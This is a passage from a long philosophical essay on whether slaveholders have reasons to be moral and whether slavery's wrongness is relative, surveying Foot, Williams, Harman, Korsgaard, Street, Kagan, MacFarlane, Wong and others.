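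Foot points out that the same is true of rules of etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not say "sorry, I was mistaken" on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. Yet the member may be right to say that he has no reason to obey. A rule can therefore apply to people regardless of what they want without giving each of them a reason to follow it. Foot thinks that nobody has explained how morality differs from etiquette in this respect.

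Foot denies that the planter is irrational to ignore morality, because people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and he doesn't defeat his. A man like him "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She suspects that people who speak of the "binding force" of morality are reporting a feeling left by strict moral teaching. A person can feel that he *has* to do his duty although nothing compels him, just as he can feel as if he is falling without moving downwards.

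Critics worried that this would destroy morality, since a good person is supposed to do what is right because it is right. Foot replies that someone can care about other people's suffering, or about liberty, for its own sake. The citizens of Leningrad held out through the German siege even though only loyalty to their city kept them going, and they could have lost that loyalty. She suggests that moral people might think of themselves as volunteers fighting together against inhumanity and oppression.

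Foot compares morality with etiquette only in how their rules relate to a person who doesn't care about them. The comparison doesn't imply that slavery matters no more than invitations do. The tourist who keeps his shoes on in the temple still breaks the rule, and the planter still does wrong. The planter's wrong is so much worse because of what happens to the slaves, which has nothing to do with what he has a reason to do.

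Foot later decided that she had been mistaken. *Furthering Philippa Foot*, a discussion on a philosophy forum, quotes an essay in which she says she had taken it for granted that reasons must rest on the agent's desires. She admits that her critics had rightly accused her of "reintroducing subjectivity at the level of rationality" while she insisted that right and wrong are objective. But this combination of views is not obviously incoherent, because whether an act is wrong may be a separate question from whether a particular person has a reason to avoid it.

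### Moral facts that need not move everyone

Some realists welcome the separation. In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) identifies what is morally right with what would be rational from a social point of view that impartially considers the interests of everyone affected. Plantation slavery is wrong by this standard, whether or not anyone disapproves of it, because it serves the interests of a few people and ignores those of many others.

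Railton argues that departures from social rationality have effects that don't depend on anyone recognising them as unjust. A society that discounts one group's interests may suffer from alienation, low morale and declining respect for authority even while everyone in it, including that group, believes it is just. This discontent helps explain why people later come to think it unjust. If this is right, moral facts explain something besides moral beliefs, which Wright had doubted.

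The discontent also creates pressure for better norms, because people whose interests lose out tend to organise and resist. Railton does not claim that this pressure always succeeds. He calls New World slavery one of the most brutally exclusionary arrangements ever to exist, and notes that it appeared late in history and lasted for centuries. He expects slow progress wherever one group is far stronger than another, since the dominant moral opinions will tend to suit the powerful. He therefore sees no need for a worldwide moral consensus. Some cultures do not accept the scientific view of the world, and nobody treats this as evidence against scientific realism.

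On this account, the planter's profits count when we ask what is rational for everyone together, but only as one man's interests among many. The answer may therefore be against his own interests. His slaveholding is wrong by this standard, but it does not follow that he has a reason to stop.

David Brink explicitly defends the separation in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). According to Harry Silverstein's review of the book, Brink denies any conceptual connection between moral claims and either motivation or reasons for action. Whether a given person has a reason to be moral then depends on what people are like and what is good for them. This also answers part of Mackie's complaint about objective values, since on Brink's view a planter could know the moral facts and still not be moved by them.

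Copp (1991) objects in *Moral realism: facts and norms* that Brink cannot explain the normativity of moral judgement, or deal adequately with a nihilist who denies that there are any moral requirements. The objection has some force. Suppose that wrongness is a fact about lost welfare. The planter can agree that slavery has this property and still take no interest in it. If we say that he *ought* to take an interest, we need to explain what this adds. Foot would say that it expresses a demand that society makes of him, and that we should not pretend it does more.

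### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams defended the connection between reasons and motivation in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He describes a person's motivational set as including loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as desires. Someone has an internal reason to do something if he could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from his motivational set. An external reason would be one he had whatever the set contained.

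A person's internal reasons can differ from what they feel like doing. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix petrol with his tonic, believing it to be gin. He thinks he has a reason to drink the mixture, but he doesn't. People can also have reasons they don't know about, and vividly imagining a situation can give them a new desire or destroy an old one. Brisbane, the newspaper editor who set out to refute a case against slavery and was persuaded by it, presumably had a reason to oppose slavery before he noticed it.

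To show what an external reason would have to be, Williams takes the story of Owen Wingrave from Henry James. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Suppose they say that there is a reason for him to join, and that his feelings make no difference to it. Williams argues as follows:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to join, it must be possible for him to act on it, so it must be able to explain his joining.
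2. A reason that exists even when he is unmoved cannot explain this by itself. He would have to come to believe in it, and be moved by believing in it.
3. He must also come to believe in it by considering the matter correctly, since a rousing speech might move him without giving him any reason.
4. So the family's claim implies that rational deliberation would lead him to want to join, whatever he wanted to begin with.
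5. But he has nothing to deliberate *from*. If he did, he would have had an internal reason all along.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are very probably all false. Finlay argues in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that readers have widely misunderstood this argument, and finds weaknesses in four versions of the usual interpretation. Opponents are most likely to resist the fourth step. They can say that "considering the matter correctly" means seeing the reasons that are there, and that this need not start from anything a person already wants. Owen is also a convenient example for Williams, because most readers think that his family are talking nonsense, but readers tend to think that the planter does have a reason to stop.

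Williams thinks we can still sensibly criticise such people. We may call a man "inconsiderate, or cruel, or selfish", or say that things would be a lot nicer if he were different. But if we insist that he also has a reason to change, we seem to Williams to be accusing him of irrationality. Williams calls this accusation "bluff" once it is clear that nothing in the man's existing motivations (his *S*) supports it, but he thinks we rarely know this. When we tell a man who claims not to care about his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we may suspect that at some level he wants to be well. Much of what abolitionists told slaveholders probably rested on a similar hope, which sometimes proved correct.

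Williams sets aside how having a reason is related to what one ought to do. His argument therefore does not settle whether to give up the claim that the planter acts wrongly or the claim that agents always have a reason not to act wrongly. One could accept everything he says about reasons and agree with Foot that the planter acts wrongly even if he has no reason to stop.

### Harman's restricted judgements

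Gilbert Harman took the other course and gave up the claim that slaveholding is wrong for the planter, though only in one sense of "wrong". He did so in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), which later appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). His thesis concerns what he calls inner judgements, which say that a particular person ought not to do something, or that it is wrong *of him* to do it. He thinks such a judgement implies that the person has reasons that could move him, and that the speaker endorses those reasons. He writes its form as:

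Ought (*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

This means roughly that, given agent *A*'s motivating attitudes *M* and considerations *C*, *D* is the act *A* has the best reasons to do. The speaker, the agent and the audience usually share the attitudes in *M*.

Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who learned as a child to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, and who is now assigned to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we told the employee that he ought not to do it, he would only laugh. Harman thinks that telling him so would be a misuse of language, because our moral considerations carry no weight with him. Harman later gave his students a similar case, in which invulnerable Martians land on Earth with no concern for human beings and no reason to spare them. Some students answered that it would not be morally wrong of the Martians to harm people.

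Harman says that what Hitler did *was* wrong and that Hitler was evil. But it sounds odd to him to say that it was wrong *of Hitler* to order the extermination of the Jews, or that Hitler ought not to have done it, because these judgements sound too weak. He uses the example of Stalin to argue that the enormity of the crime does not explain this. Someone who believes that Stalin foresaw millions of deaths, dreaded them, and went ahead in anguish because the alternative looked even worse could say quite naturally that Stalin ought not to have done it. Harman concludes that the judgements about Hitler sound odd because Hitler was beyond the reach of the relevant moral considerations.

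The comparison does not quite establish this, because the story about Stalin differs from Hitler's case in two ways. In the story, moral considerations could move Stalin, and he also faces an agonising decision. "He ought not to have done it" is a natural remark about someone who chose wrongly between two terrible options, and it might sound feeble about Hitler only because he faced no such choice.

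Under Harman's restriction, the woman can still call slavery unjust, because his relativism does not cover the judgement that an institution is unjust. She can also call the planter evil and say that what he does is wrong. She can say that he "ought not" to own people if she means only that it is terrible that he does. But she cannot say that it is wrong *of him*. The restriction would not rule out that judgement about most actual slaveholders, since many shared a religion and many principles with the abolitionists who criticised them.

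### Reasons that do not depend on desire

T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit reject the claim that a person's reasons depend on what could move him. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon treats a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of something. On this view, a slave's pain counts against flogging him even if the planter is indifferent to it. If so, all slaveholders have a reason to stop, and morality has universal authority in at least this case.

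Parfit's best-known example against desire-based theories is about how a man treats himself. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* describes the man as caring equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future, except that he has "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". On Tuesdays he minds pain as much as anyone, but on any other day he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. He has made no mistake about the facts. Parfit thinks he obviously has a reason to avoid the agony, even though none of his present desires gives him one.

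Sharon Street, who bases a person's reasons on that person's own values, has defended the man. Richard Chappell, who disagrees with her, discusses her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street points out that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, with the earlier ones planning for the Tuesday self to suffer. This conflict may be part of what seems irrational to us.

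The example also gives more support to the claim that we have a reason to avoid our own agony than to the claim that the planter has a reason to spare his slaves. The man himself will suffer next Tuesday, and will hate it when it comes, but the planter will never become one of his slaves. Someone could therefore accept that we all have a reason to avoid our own future agony, whatever we now want, and deny that we all have a reason to spare other people. Parfit thought we have reasons of both kinds, but getting from the first to the second takes a separate argument.

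Scanlon has a better reply to Williams on cruelty. Williams wants to call the planter cruel without saying that he has a reason to change. Scanlon suggests that when we call someone cruel, we are already saying that he fails to see the force of the reasons other people's pain gives him. Scanlon would not call the planter irrational, because he keeps that word for people who fail to follow their own judgements about reasons, so Williams's charge of "bluff" doesn't apply to him. Williams could answer that a cruel man is one who doesn't mind the pain he causes, and that we can describe this trait without mentioning reasons. But people don't usually call someone cruel just to describe his psychology, so Scanlon seems closer to what they mean.

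### Whether the planter could exist

The remaining option is to deny that clear thinking would leave the planter unmoved. Kant thought that knowing an act is right is enough on its own to give a person a reason to do it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with Williams's. Kant's modern followers try to show that anyone who reasons well enough will find that his own commitments give him a reason not to enslave people.

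Christine Korsgaard's argument, from *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from the fact that the planter values something. It goes roughly like this:

1. The planter wants to get his tobacco in before the rain. Since he can reflect on his desires, he can ask whether this one gives him a reason to act.
2. He decides that it does because of how he thinks of himself, perhaps as a good farmer or a provider for his family.
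3. He needs some such picture of himself only because he is human, a creature that cannot act without taking something to be a reason. So if he values any of his ends, he must value his own humanity, meaning his capacity to set ends for himself.
4. His slaves have the same capacity, so he must value their humanity too.

If the argument works, the planter is less consistent than he seemed, because every order he gives about the tobacco commits him to opposing slavery. He would then have a reason to stop that depends only on his valuing something, as everyone who acts must.

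Many critics deny that the planter must value other people's humanity because he values his own. A father values his own children without having to value everyone's children equally, and the planter may value his own capacity for choice because it is *his*. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. When a slave cries out for the planter to stop, she argues, he hears someone giving him a reason and cannot hear the cry as mere noise. But the planter could fully understand the slave and take the cry to show only what the slave has reason to want. He may see that a runaway has an excellent reason to run and still think, without any apparent failure to understand, that he himself has an excellent reason to send the dogs after him.

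In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defines a person's reasons by what that person would want if he were fully rational, and does not look for opposition to slavery hidden in the planter's choices. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes looking for general desires that would unify and justify one's particular ones, even if this means giving some of them up. Smith claims that fully rational people would all want the same things to happen in the same circumstances. If they would all want slaveholders to free their slaves, then the planter has a reason to free his, even if he is far from seeing it.

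Smith sees some evidence for convergence in the fact that moral argument has helped to settle old disputes, including the one over slavery. This evidence is weaker than it looks, given Pleasants's and Brown's doubts about how much argument achieved. We also can't infer much from people's agreement today about where *every* rational agent would end up, whatever he began by wanting. The planter's desires already fit together, and it is unclear why seeking greater unity among them should lead him to care about his slaves, when it might instead lead him to give up some leftover pity.

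Smith accepts that if fully rational people would not agree, nobody has any normative reasons, because the idea of a reason presupposes that they would. But it would be strange if the possibility of one thoroughly consistent planter meant that the abolitionists had no reason to oppose him either.

### Street's Caligula

Street accepts that someone like the planter could exist, and she discusses a more extreme case, Gibbard's Caligula, the coherent torturer. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) uses Caligula to distinguish three groups of philosophers. Kantians think no such agent is possible. Realists think he is possible but that it would be wrong for him to act on his values. Humeans, including Street, think he is possible and could have a reason to torture. Ronald Dworkin held that realism must be the more plausible view even if realists can't meet Street's challenge to it.

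Street accepts the conclusion and tries to make it less shocking. A comment on a post by the blogger exapologist (2013) notes that she does this partly by setting aside our linguistic intuitions about the case. The claim that Caligula has a reason to torture people sounds outrageous if we hear it as a claim about moral reasons, but Street means what he has reason to do overall, given everything he values. Her view also doesn't oblige anyone to let him do it. His victims have reasons to resist, and the rest of us have reasons to lock him up. Similarly, the abolitionists have every reason to free the planter's slaves, even if he has no reason to free them.

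She adds that a truly coherent Caligula would be a stranger creature than any human tyrant. Real tyrants have friends, fears and excuses, and we tend to give Caligula these without noticing when we imagine him. This seems right, and it applies to the planter too. Real slaveholders wrote long books defending slavery, which they would hardly have done if they had not cared about justifying it.

Street also turns the example against realists. If there are truths about reasons independent of what anyone values, she argues, then coherent eccentrics such as Caligula, or a man who lives to count blades of grass, are hopeless at recognising them. So many coherent sets of values are possible that we have probably missed the truth too, unless we were as lucky as someone who wins a lottery. Chappell answers in *Moral Lottery* (2011) that the comparison depends on the odds. We know that each lottery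 ticket has the same small chance because we know how lotteries work, but we have no comparable grounds for thinking that "torture is good" is as likely to be true as "torture is bad".

Chappell is right that nobody has to start by treating all sets of values as equally likely to be correct. But Caligula can say the same, and he will consider his own values the most likely to be correct. The realist then has to say that we are entitled to trust our starting point and he isn't, simply because ours is better. That may be true, but it doesn't help someone who wanted grounds that Caligula could recognise.

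### Arguments and possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He argues that for any argument, however convincing, some possible mind would reject it. He first points out that a claim about every mind that a trillion bits could specify has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. But that number alone does not establish his conclusion, because the claim that a trillion bits are enough to specify each of these minds has just as many chances to be false and is true of them all.

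Yudkowsky's main argument is that minds are physical systems. Suppose that a mind accepts an argument when a certain transistor puts out +3 volts. We could build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at the right moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so that this mind rejects the argument. Nothing in the argument can prevent this, since "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them. Yudkowsky wanted to warn people against expecting any sufficiently advanced AI to discover the true morality for itself.

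The same is true outside morality. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A familiar rule puts the chance that the next ball will be red at 5/7. Yudkowsky points out that a mind with different starting assumptions about the barrel could follow the laws of probability just as faithfully and arrive at 2/7. He thinks people find this upsetting because they assume that a claim must be an arbitrary opinion if some minds could never be persuaded of it. But it would be odd to give up the claim that the sky is blue because someone could build a machine that denied it. The woman can likewise accept that some possible minds would never condemn slavery and still think they are wrong.

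Korsgaard and Smith can agree with Yudkowsky about the grey man, because they claim only that agents who reason well would agree, and a mind built to reverse its own conclusions does not reason well. His barrel example is a more serious problem for them, because the mind that arrives at 2/7 is not built to reverse its conclusions and makes no calculation errors. If values can differ in the way starting assumptions about a barrel can, the planter might also reason without error and never find a reason to stop.

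## Whether slavery could be wrong for us and not for others

If a planter could reason without error and never find a reason to free his slaves, someone might say that slavery is wrong for the woman who condemns it but not for him. This may only mean that he doesn't think slavery is wrong, which nobody disputes. A moral relativist makes a stronger claim, that "slavery is wrong" is true relative to some moral frameworks and not others. But relativists disagree about whose framework matters, and on some of their views the woman can still condemn every slaveholder who ever lived.

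### Whose framework counts

Suppose an Athenian called Callias buys a captured Thracian in the market. An American abolitionist reads about it and says "that was wrong". Callias would have said "that was not wrong". The abolitionist's moral code condemns all slavery, and the code of Athens, let us assume, permits enslaving foreigners.

Agent relativists judge an act by the moral framework of the person who does it, which they usually take to be his society's code. Callias is the buyer, so on this view the Athenian code applies no matter who is speaking, and the abolitionist's claim is false.

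Speaker relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the framework of the person making it. "That was wrong" then means roughly "my code forbids that". If one person's code forbids slavery and another's permits it, the first speaks truly in saying that slavery is wrong and the second speaks truly in denying it, just as one person can truly say "I am hungry" while another truly says "I am not hungry".

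Assessor relativists judge a claim by the framework of whoever is evaluating it, who may be a third person reading about it centuries later. The American philosopher John MacFarlane developed this idea, mainly for subjects other than morality. MacFarlane (2016), in *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman*, mentions an invented word, "noy", which works like "now" but refers to the time when somebody evaluates the sentence. If a man writes "it is raining noy" on a wet Monday and his sister reads it on a dry Thursday, she should call it false. No natural language has such a word, but MacFarlane thinks that "tasty" depends in a similar way on the tastes of whoever is evaluating the claim.

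| | Abolitionist: "That was wrong" | Callias: "That was not wrong" | Do they contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent relativism** | False | True | Yes |
| **Speaker relativism** | True | True | No |
| **Assessor relativism, by her code** | True | False | Yes |
| **Assessor relativism, by his code** | False | True | Yes |

Only agent relativism exempts Callias, because it makes the wrongness of his acts depend on his own framework. If the relevant framework is the speaker's or the assessor's, the abolitionist can condemn him by her own code, which covers slaveholders everywhere. Her judgement then applies to everyone, even though its truth is relative.

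### The code of one's own society

In *Relativism*, Shelly Kagan takes the usual form of relativism to be the view that people ought to conform to their society's code. He points out that this leaves open which code applies to a person. If the abolitionist moved to Athens and bought a slave, she would be doing wrong if her home society's code still governed her, but not if the local code did. A person may also be an American, a Hindu and a member of the Mob, and it is unclear which of the three codes they should follow.

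It is also unclear what makes a code the code of a society. Kagan suggests that enough of the members must accept it, just as the rules of Spanish grammar in Mexico depend on what most speakers accept. In Athens, however, slaves considerably outnumbered male citizens. If the slaves' opinions count, Athens may have had no code that permitted slavery. If they don't count, the people with the power to exclude the slaves also decided what was right.

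Miranda Fricker, in *Styles of Moral Relativism*, discusses a similar example, in which some medieval samurai are said to have tested their swords by trying to cut through a random passer-by with one blow. Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams doubted that the passers-by approved of this custom. Neil Levy, whom Fricker quotes, objects that if we call the custom permissible in medieval Japan, we let the samurai decide what counts as morality for everyone.

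Kagan raises another difficulty for agent relativism, which is that the principles in moral codes seem to be about everybody. A code that condemns slavery does not normally include the qualification "for members of this society". If we take the principles at face value, agent relativism implies that whenever two codes conflict, both are false. To avoid this, an agent relativist can say that each code tacitly covers only its own members, just as "on the left" tacitly refers to somebody's point of view. But then a code that permits slavery and a code that condemns it don't conflict, because they are about different people, and neither code can be mistaken about its own members.

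This makes reform look odd. An Athenian who said that slavery was wrong might have been correcting a common misunderstanding of what the Athenian code implied. But if the code did permit slavery, his claim was false. Kagan notes that if he had persuaded enough people, the claim would have become true, as an ungrammatical phrase becomes grammatical once enough people use it. This seems right for grammar but not for slavery, since it implies that Aristotle's contemporaries who called slavery unjust would have been mistaken simply because they were outnumbered.

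Kagan thinks surprisingly little can be said for agent relativism. Societies have disagreed about the shape of the earth, but nobody concludes from this that its shape varies from one society to another. Agent relativism doesn't help a woman who condemns Athenian slavery without expecting the Athenians to agree, because it implies that they were right about their own conduct and she is wrong.

### Relativism as a kind of realism

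Kagan argues that relativism need not be a form of scepticism about morality, though people often treat it as one. An agent relativist believes there are facts about what each person ought to do. Kagan compares them to facts about diet. Someone short of calcium should eat plenty of dairy and someone who is lactose intolerant should avoid it, and a person can be wrong about which advice applies to him.

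Sayre-McCord (1991), in *Being a realist about relativism (in ethics)*, defends combining moral realism with relativism. He takes realism about a subject to require only that claims about it, taken literally, are true or false, and that some of them are true. The truth need not be the same for every society. If Athenian law and custom forbade enslaving a fellow citizen, then on agent relativism it was a fact that Callias ought not to do it, even if he thought otherwise. The truth would depend on the community's opinion, but not on any individual's.

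Kagan accepts that such facts are not objective in the way facts about chemistry are, because they depend on people's attitudes, as facts about fashion do. He sees little point in arguing over whether to call them objective. Sepielli, in *More on Relativism*, questions whether dependence on a standard sets relativism apart, since utilitarians also make rightness depend on something, namely how acts affect well-being. But utilitarianism, unlike a relativism based on social approval, can still be objective in the strict sense, because a slave's misery is not an opinion about slavery.

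A relativist theory could still be objective if it made moral truth vary between societies without making it depend on what anyone thinks or feels. Kagan mentions that a society's climate or history might determine which moral code is valid for it, though this would be a strange theory.

Gonzalez-Cabrera (2025), in *Beyond minimalism*, objects to defining realism without objectivity. An assessor relativist can agree that moral claims are true or false, and that some are true, while holding that the same claim may be true as one person assesses it and false as another does. It is then hard to say whether the claim is "straightforwardly" true in the way a realist wants. Gonzalez-Cabrera concludes that realism must require objectivity. The objection seems strong against assessor relativism, but it has less force against agent relativism, on which there is one correct answer about Callias whoever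 asks.

### Whether the abolitionist and Callias disagree

The most familiar objection to speaker relativism is that it can't account for moral disagreement. On this view, the abolitionist is saying that her code forbids the purchase and Callias is saying that his doesn't, so each could accept what the other said. The repaired sentimentalist formula had the same problem in the case of the drugged slave owner.

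One reply, Stevenson's, is that the abolitionist and Callias disagree in attitude. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, David Velleman describes two African peoples, the Kikuyu and the Mbuti. Only the Mbuti think female circumcision is wrong. According to relativism, there is no proposition that one people accepts and the other denies, but they still have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women. Likewise, the abolitionist wants the Thracian freed and Callias wants to keep him as a slave.

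That is a conflict, and for the Thracian it is the one that matters. But it doesn't explain why the abolitionist would naturally tell Callias "that's false". MacFarlane grants that two people disagree in a way when one proposes the cinema and the other would rather go to the ballet. He thinks there is more to a dispute about whether Vegemite is tasty, because the two claims can't both be accurate. Assessor relativism preserves this feature for moral claims, since by any one code at most one of the abolitionist and Callias is right.

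The theories also differ over whether people should retract their earlier judgements when their standards change. Suppose that when Brisbane, the newspaper editor, became an abolitionist, his moral standards changed and not just his opinion of what they implied. On speaker relativism, what he had printed in defence of slavery was true by the standards he held at the time, so he had nothing to retract. On assessor relativism, he should judge the old articles by his new standards and retract them, as we would expect an abolitionist to do.

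A view that MacFarlane calls nonindexical contextualism falls between these theories. On this view, the abolitionist asserts what Callias denies, but each assertion is accurate if it fits the speaker's own framework. Berit Brogaard, in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, argues that a contextualist theory can explain how people use moral words just as well as assessor relativism does, without making truth depend on who is assessing. MacFarlane thinks the philosophically interesting line is between theories that allow truth to vary with the assessor and theories that don't.

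### Disagreement without a mistake

The German philosopher Max Kölbel wanted to show that two people can disagree although neither has made a mistake. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, starts with an argument that this is impossible. Applied to Callias, it runs:

1. The abolitionist believes that the purchase was wrong, and Callias believes that it was not.
2. If it was wrong, Callias believes something untrue.
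3. If it was not wrong, the abolitionist believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So one of them has made a mistake.

Kölbel gives up step 4. He holds that a claim can be true from one perspective and not from another, and that a person makes a mistake only if she believes something that is untrue from her own perspective. Callias and the abolitionist can then believe contradictory things without either making a mistake.

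Kölbel takes most of his examples from taste, such as whether Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, because he thinks people find faultless disagreement most plausible there. Few people find it plausible about slavery. Dugas (2018), in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that the faultlessness Kölbel secures isn't what people ordinarily have in mind. This seems right, since even a bigot's belief can fit the bigot's own perspective, and a person who says that nobody is at fault usually means more than that.

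MacFarlane is careful not to extend his theory of taste to morality. People are willing to call a food tasty because they like it, even when they know that others don't, so it is difficult to defend the view that tastiness is objective. He thinks the corresponding view about "morally right" is much easier to defend. He takes no position on moral relativism, though he thinks assessor relativism would be the best form of it. One argument he considers promising is that "tasty" seems to mean "tastes good", so if the word "good" is what makes "tasty" depend on the assessor, "good person" and "good action" might depend on the assessor too.

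Sodoma (2023) observes that relativists tend either to fail to account for disagreement between communities or to make it always faultless, so that meeting people who disagree gives nobody a reason to reconsider. She proposes that the two sides are negotiating which moral norms to adopt. This works well for communities that have to live together, but it doesn't explain the abolitionist's disagreement with ancient Athens, since the two can't negotiate.

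Assessor relativism suits the woman best of the relativist theories in the table. She can call all slavery wrong and say that anyone who denies it is mistaken, without demanding that they agree, because she knows they are assessing the claim by other standards. But she must also accept that a slaveholder who correctly assesses her claim by his own standards will find it false, and that there is no further question about which of them is right.

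### Prinz's route from feeling to relativism

Hume based morality on feeling without becoming a relativist. Jesse Prinz, whose view Wilson called "Anthropological Antirealism", starts from much the same place and arrives at speaker relativism. His argument in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) goes roughly like this:

1. To think an act wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it, meaning a disposition to feel anger or disgust when others do it and guilt or shame when one does it oneself.
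2. An act is wrong relative to a person if that person has such a sentiment towards it.
3. People acquire many of their sentiments from their culture, and cultures differ.
4. No moral fact beyond these sentiments makes one set of them correct.
5. So the same act can be wrong relative to one person and not relative to another.

Fricker remarks that subjectivism about value lends itself to relativism but doesn't lead to it on its own. Prinz adds step 3. Hume could accept that people's feelings about slavery have differed enormously and still reply that Roman masters never considered it from the common point of view. Prinz is right against Hume only if some of these differences would remain once everyone had considered slavery from that point of view. The history of slavery doesn't settle whether they would, because masters had such strong reasons to avoid considering it that way.

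Prinz allows people to criticise a moral outlook for resting on factual errors, being inconsistent, or making people miserable, but he doesn't think such criticism appeals to a morality above all the others. On his view, the woman speaks truly when she says that Callias acted wrongly, because she has the sentiment. She can also want others to share it. But if Callias lacks the sentiment, he also speaks truly when he denies that he acted wrongly, and this is harder to accept than his disagreeing with her.

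### Wong's limits on adequate moralities

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), the American philosopher David Wong argues that there is more than one true morality but that many moralities are not true. Magni quotes Wong's definition of relativism as the view that "no one system of morality is universally valid", and points out that this allows some systems to be more valid than others.

Wong treats a morality as something people develop to make cooperation possible and to help individuals order their conflicting desires and find lives worth living. Human nature limits the ways a morality can do this. For instance, Wong thinks every adequate morality must include some norm of reciprocity, because people won't go on helping those who never help them back. He also thinks an adequate morality must be justifiable to the people it governs without relying on falsehoods. Several moralities may meet these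 requirements. One might put individual rights first and another the good of the community, and Wong thinks there need be no fact about which is best.

Slavery does badly on these tests. Aristotle's theory of natural slaves depended on a falsehood, and a master who relied on force alone offered his slaves no justification. If no adequate morality could permit slavery as people have actually practised it, Wong can say it was wrong everywhere and still deny that there is a single true morality. The woman can then condemn Callias and leave open many other moral questions on which societies differ.

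Wong's argument depends on whether his tests for a morality follow from the jobs he gives it. Free Athenians cooperated effectively with one another for generations while owning slaves. If morality's only job is to make cooperation possible, their code may have done it well enough. The requirement to justify the code to the slaves as well looks more like a moral principle of equal respect, which Aristotle would have rejected, than a condition for cooperation. It is a good principle, but Wong can't assume it if he is explaining which moralities are true.

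### Williams on ways of life nobody can now adopt

Bernard Williams did not think moral values were objective, but he denied that relativism follows. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he points out that two moral outlooks may each make claims about the whole world even if no argument could reconcile them. People who come across human sacrifice for the first time may be horrified without having misunderstood anything, since somebody has deliberately killed a captive.

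Williams also rejected the idea that "wrong" always tacitly meant "wrong for us". An isolated society has no reason to restrict its words in this way, since it has not yet thought of any alternative to "us". Once it meets another society, it has to respond to what it finds there. In a later essay, which Fricker quotes in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, he says that relativism always comes "too early or too late", because when two groups meet "there is a new 'we' to be negotiated".

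Still, he thought it inadequate just to go on saying that we are right and everyone else is wrong. He proposed instead that we distinguish between two kinds of confrontation with another outlook:

- A confrontation is *real* if there are people for whom both outlooks are real options. An outlook is a real option for people who already have it, or who could live by it in their actual circumstances without extensive self-deception or losing their hold on reality.
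- A confrontation is *notional* if people know about both outlooks but at least one of them is not a real option.

Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. Enthusiasts could copy the clothes and ceremonies, but not the world in which that life made sense. Members of a traditional society, however, can often take up modern life even when we can't take up theirs.

Williams's view, which he called the relativism of distance, holds that words such as "right" and "wrong" are out of place in a notional confrontation. An agent relativist would say that the samurai's conduct was right for him, whereas Williams said only that we need not make certain judgements about the samurai. He asked how imagining oneself as "Kant at the court of King Arthur", disapproving of the injustices there, would affect anyone's ethical thought.

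Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. That theory isn't a real option for us either, but we don't hesitate to call it false. Williams therefore needed a reason to treat ethics differently. Fricker thinks his reason was that moral judgement is mainly for deciding how to live, so it loses its point when nobody could live in the way under discussion.

She objects that the test excludes far too much. Modern people could not sincerely take up Victorian attitudes to women and social rank, yet Williams did not want to stop anyone from judging the Victorians. She also doubts that Western liberals could adopt the outlook of a Yemeni village, although he insisted that all confrontations between present-day cultures are real. Heysse (2010) suggests in *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* that these confrontations are real because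 we all have to live on the same planet, whether or not we could convert to another culture's outlook, which answers her objection about the village but not the one about the Victorians.

Fricker's more basic objection is that people also use moral judgements to make sense of the past. She seems right, because a historian who describes the Athenian silver mines without any word such as "cruel" has left out something true about them.

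### Necessity and justice in Greece

Williams thought that justice "may" be an exception to the relativism of distance, but he left the matter open. "Unjust" applies to a whole society, and we can use it without asking whether anyone was to blame. Past societies also had their own ideas of justice, from which ours descend, so we are not imposing a wholly foreign idea on them. And we can ask whether people accepted the official defence of a hierarchy only because of the power it was supposed to justify.

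In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Williams argues that most ancient Greeks thought slavery necessary for the political and cultural life that free people enjoyed, but did not infer that it was just. Becoming a slave was a terrible piece of luck. In a passage that Fricker quotes, he says that life based on slavery "left no space, effectively, for the question of its justice to be raised".

Wiggins challenged anyone who thought there was something else to think about slavery than that it is wrong to describe a workable scheme of ideas without notions such as justice. Fricker believes that Williams met this challenge, but Williams met it only in part, because the Greeks had the notion of justice and mostly did not apply it to slavery. Some did, including the opponents of slavery whom Aristotle reports.

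If Williams is right about most Greeks, the woman disagrees with them less than she feared. She contradicts Aristotle, but not a Greek who thought slavery necessary and never asked whether it was just, because he had no view on its justice. She can call slavery unjust without expecting him to have thought so.

She might still dispute that slavery was necessary. Williams was unsure that the Greeks had any real alternative, and it is hard to know what would have become of Athens without slaves. But slavery was necessary only to a way of life that the slaves did not share. If free Athenians could not have lived as they did without owning people, that may explain why they seldom asked whether slavery was just, but it doesn't make slavery just. Williams thought that modern societies also treat some of their own brutal and arbitrary arrangements as necessary and seldom ask whether they are just.

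## When one may demand that others agree

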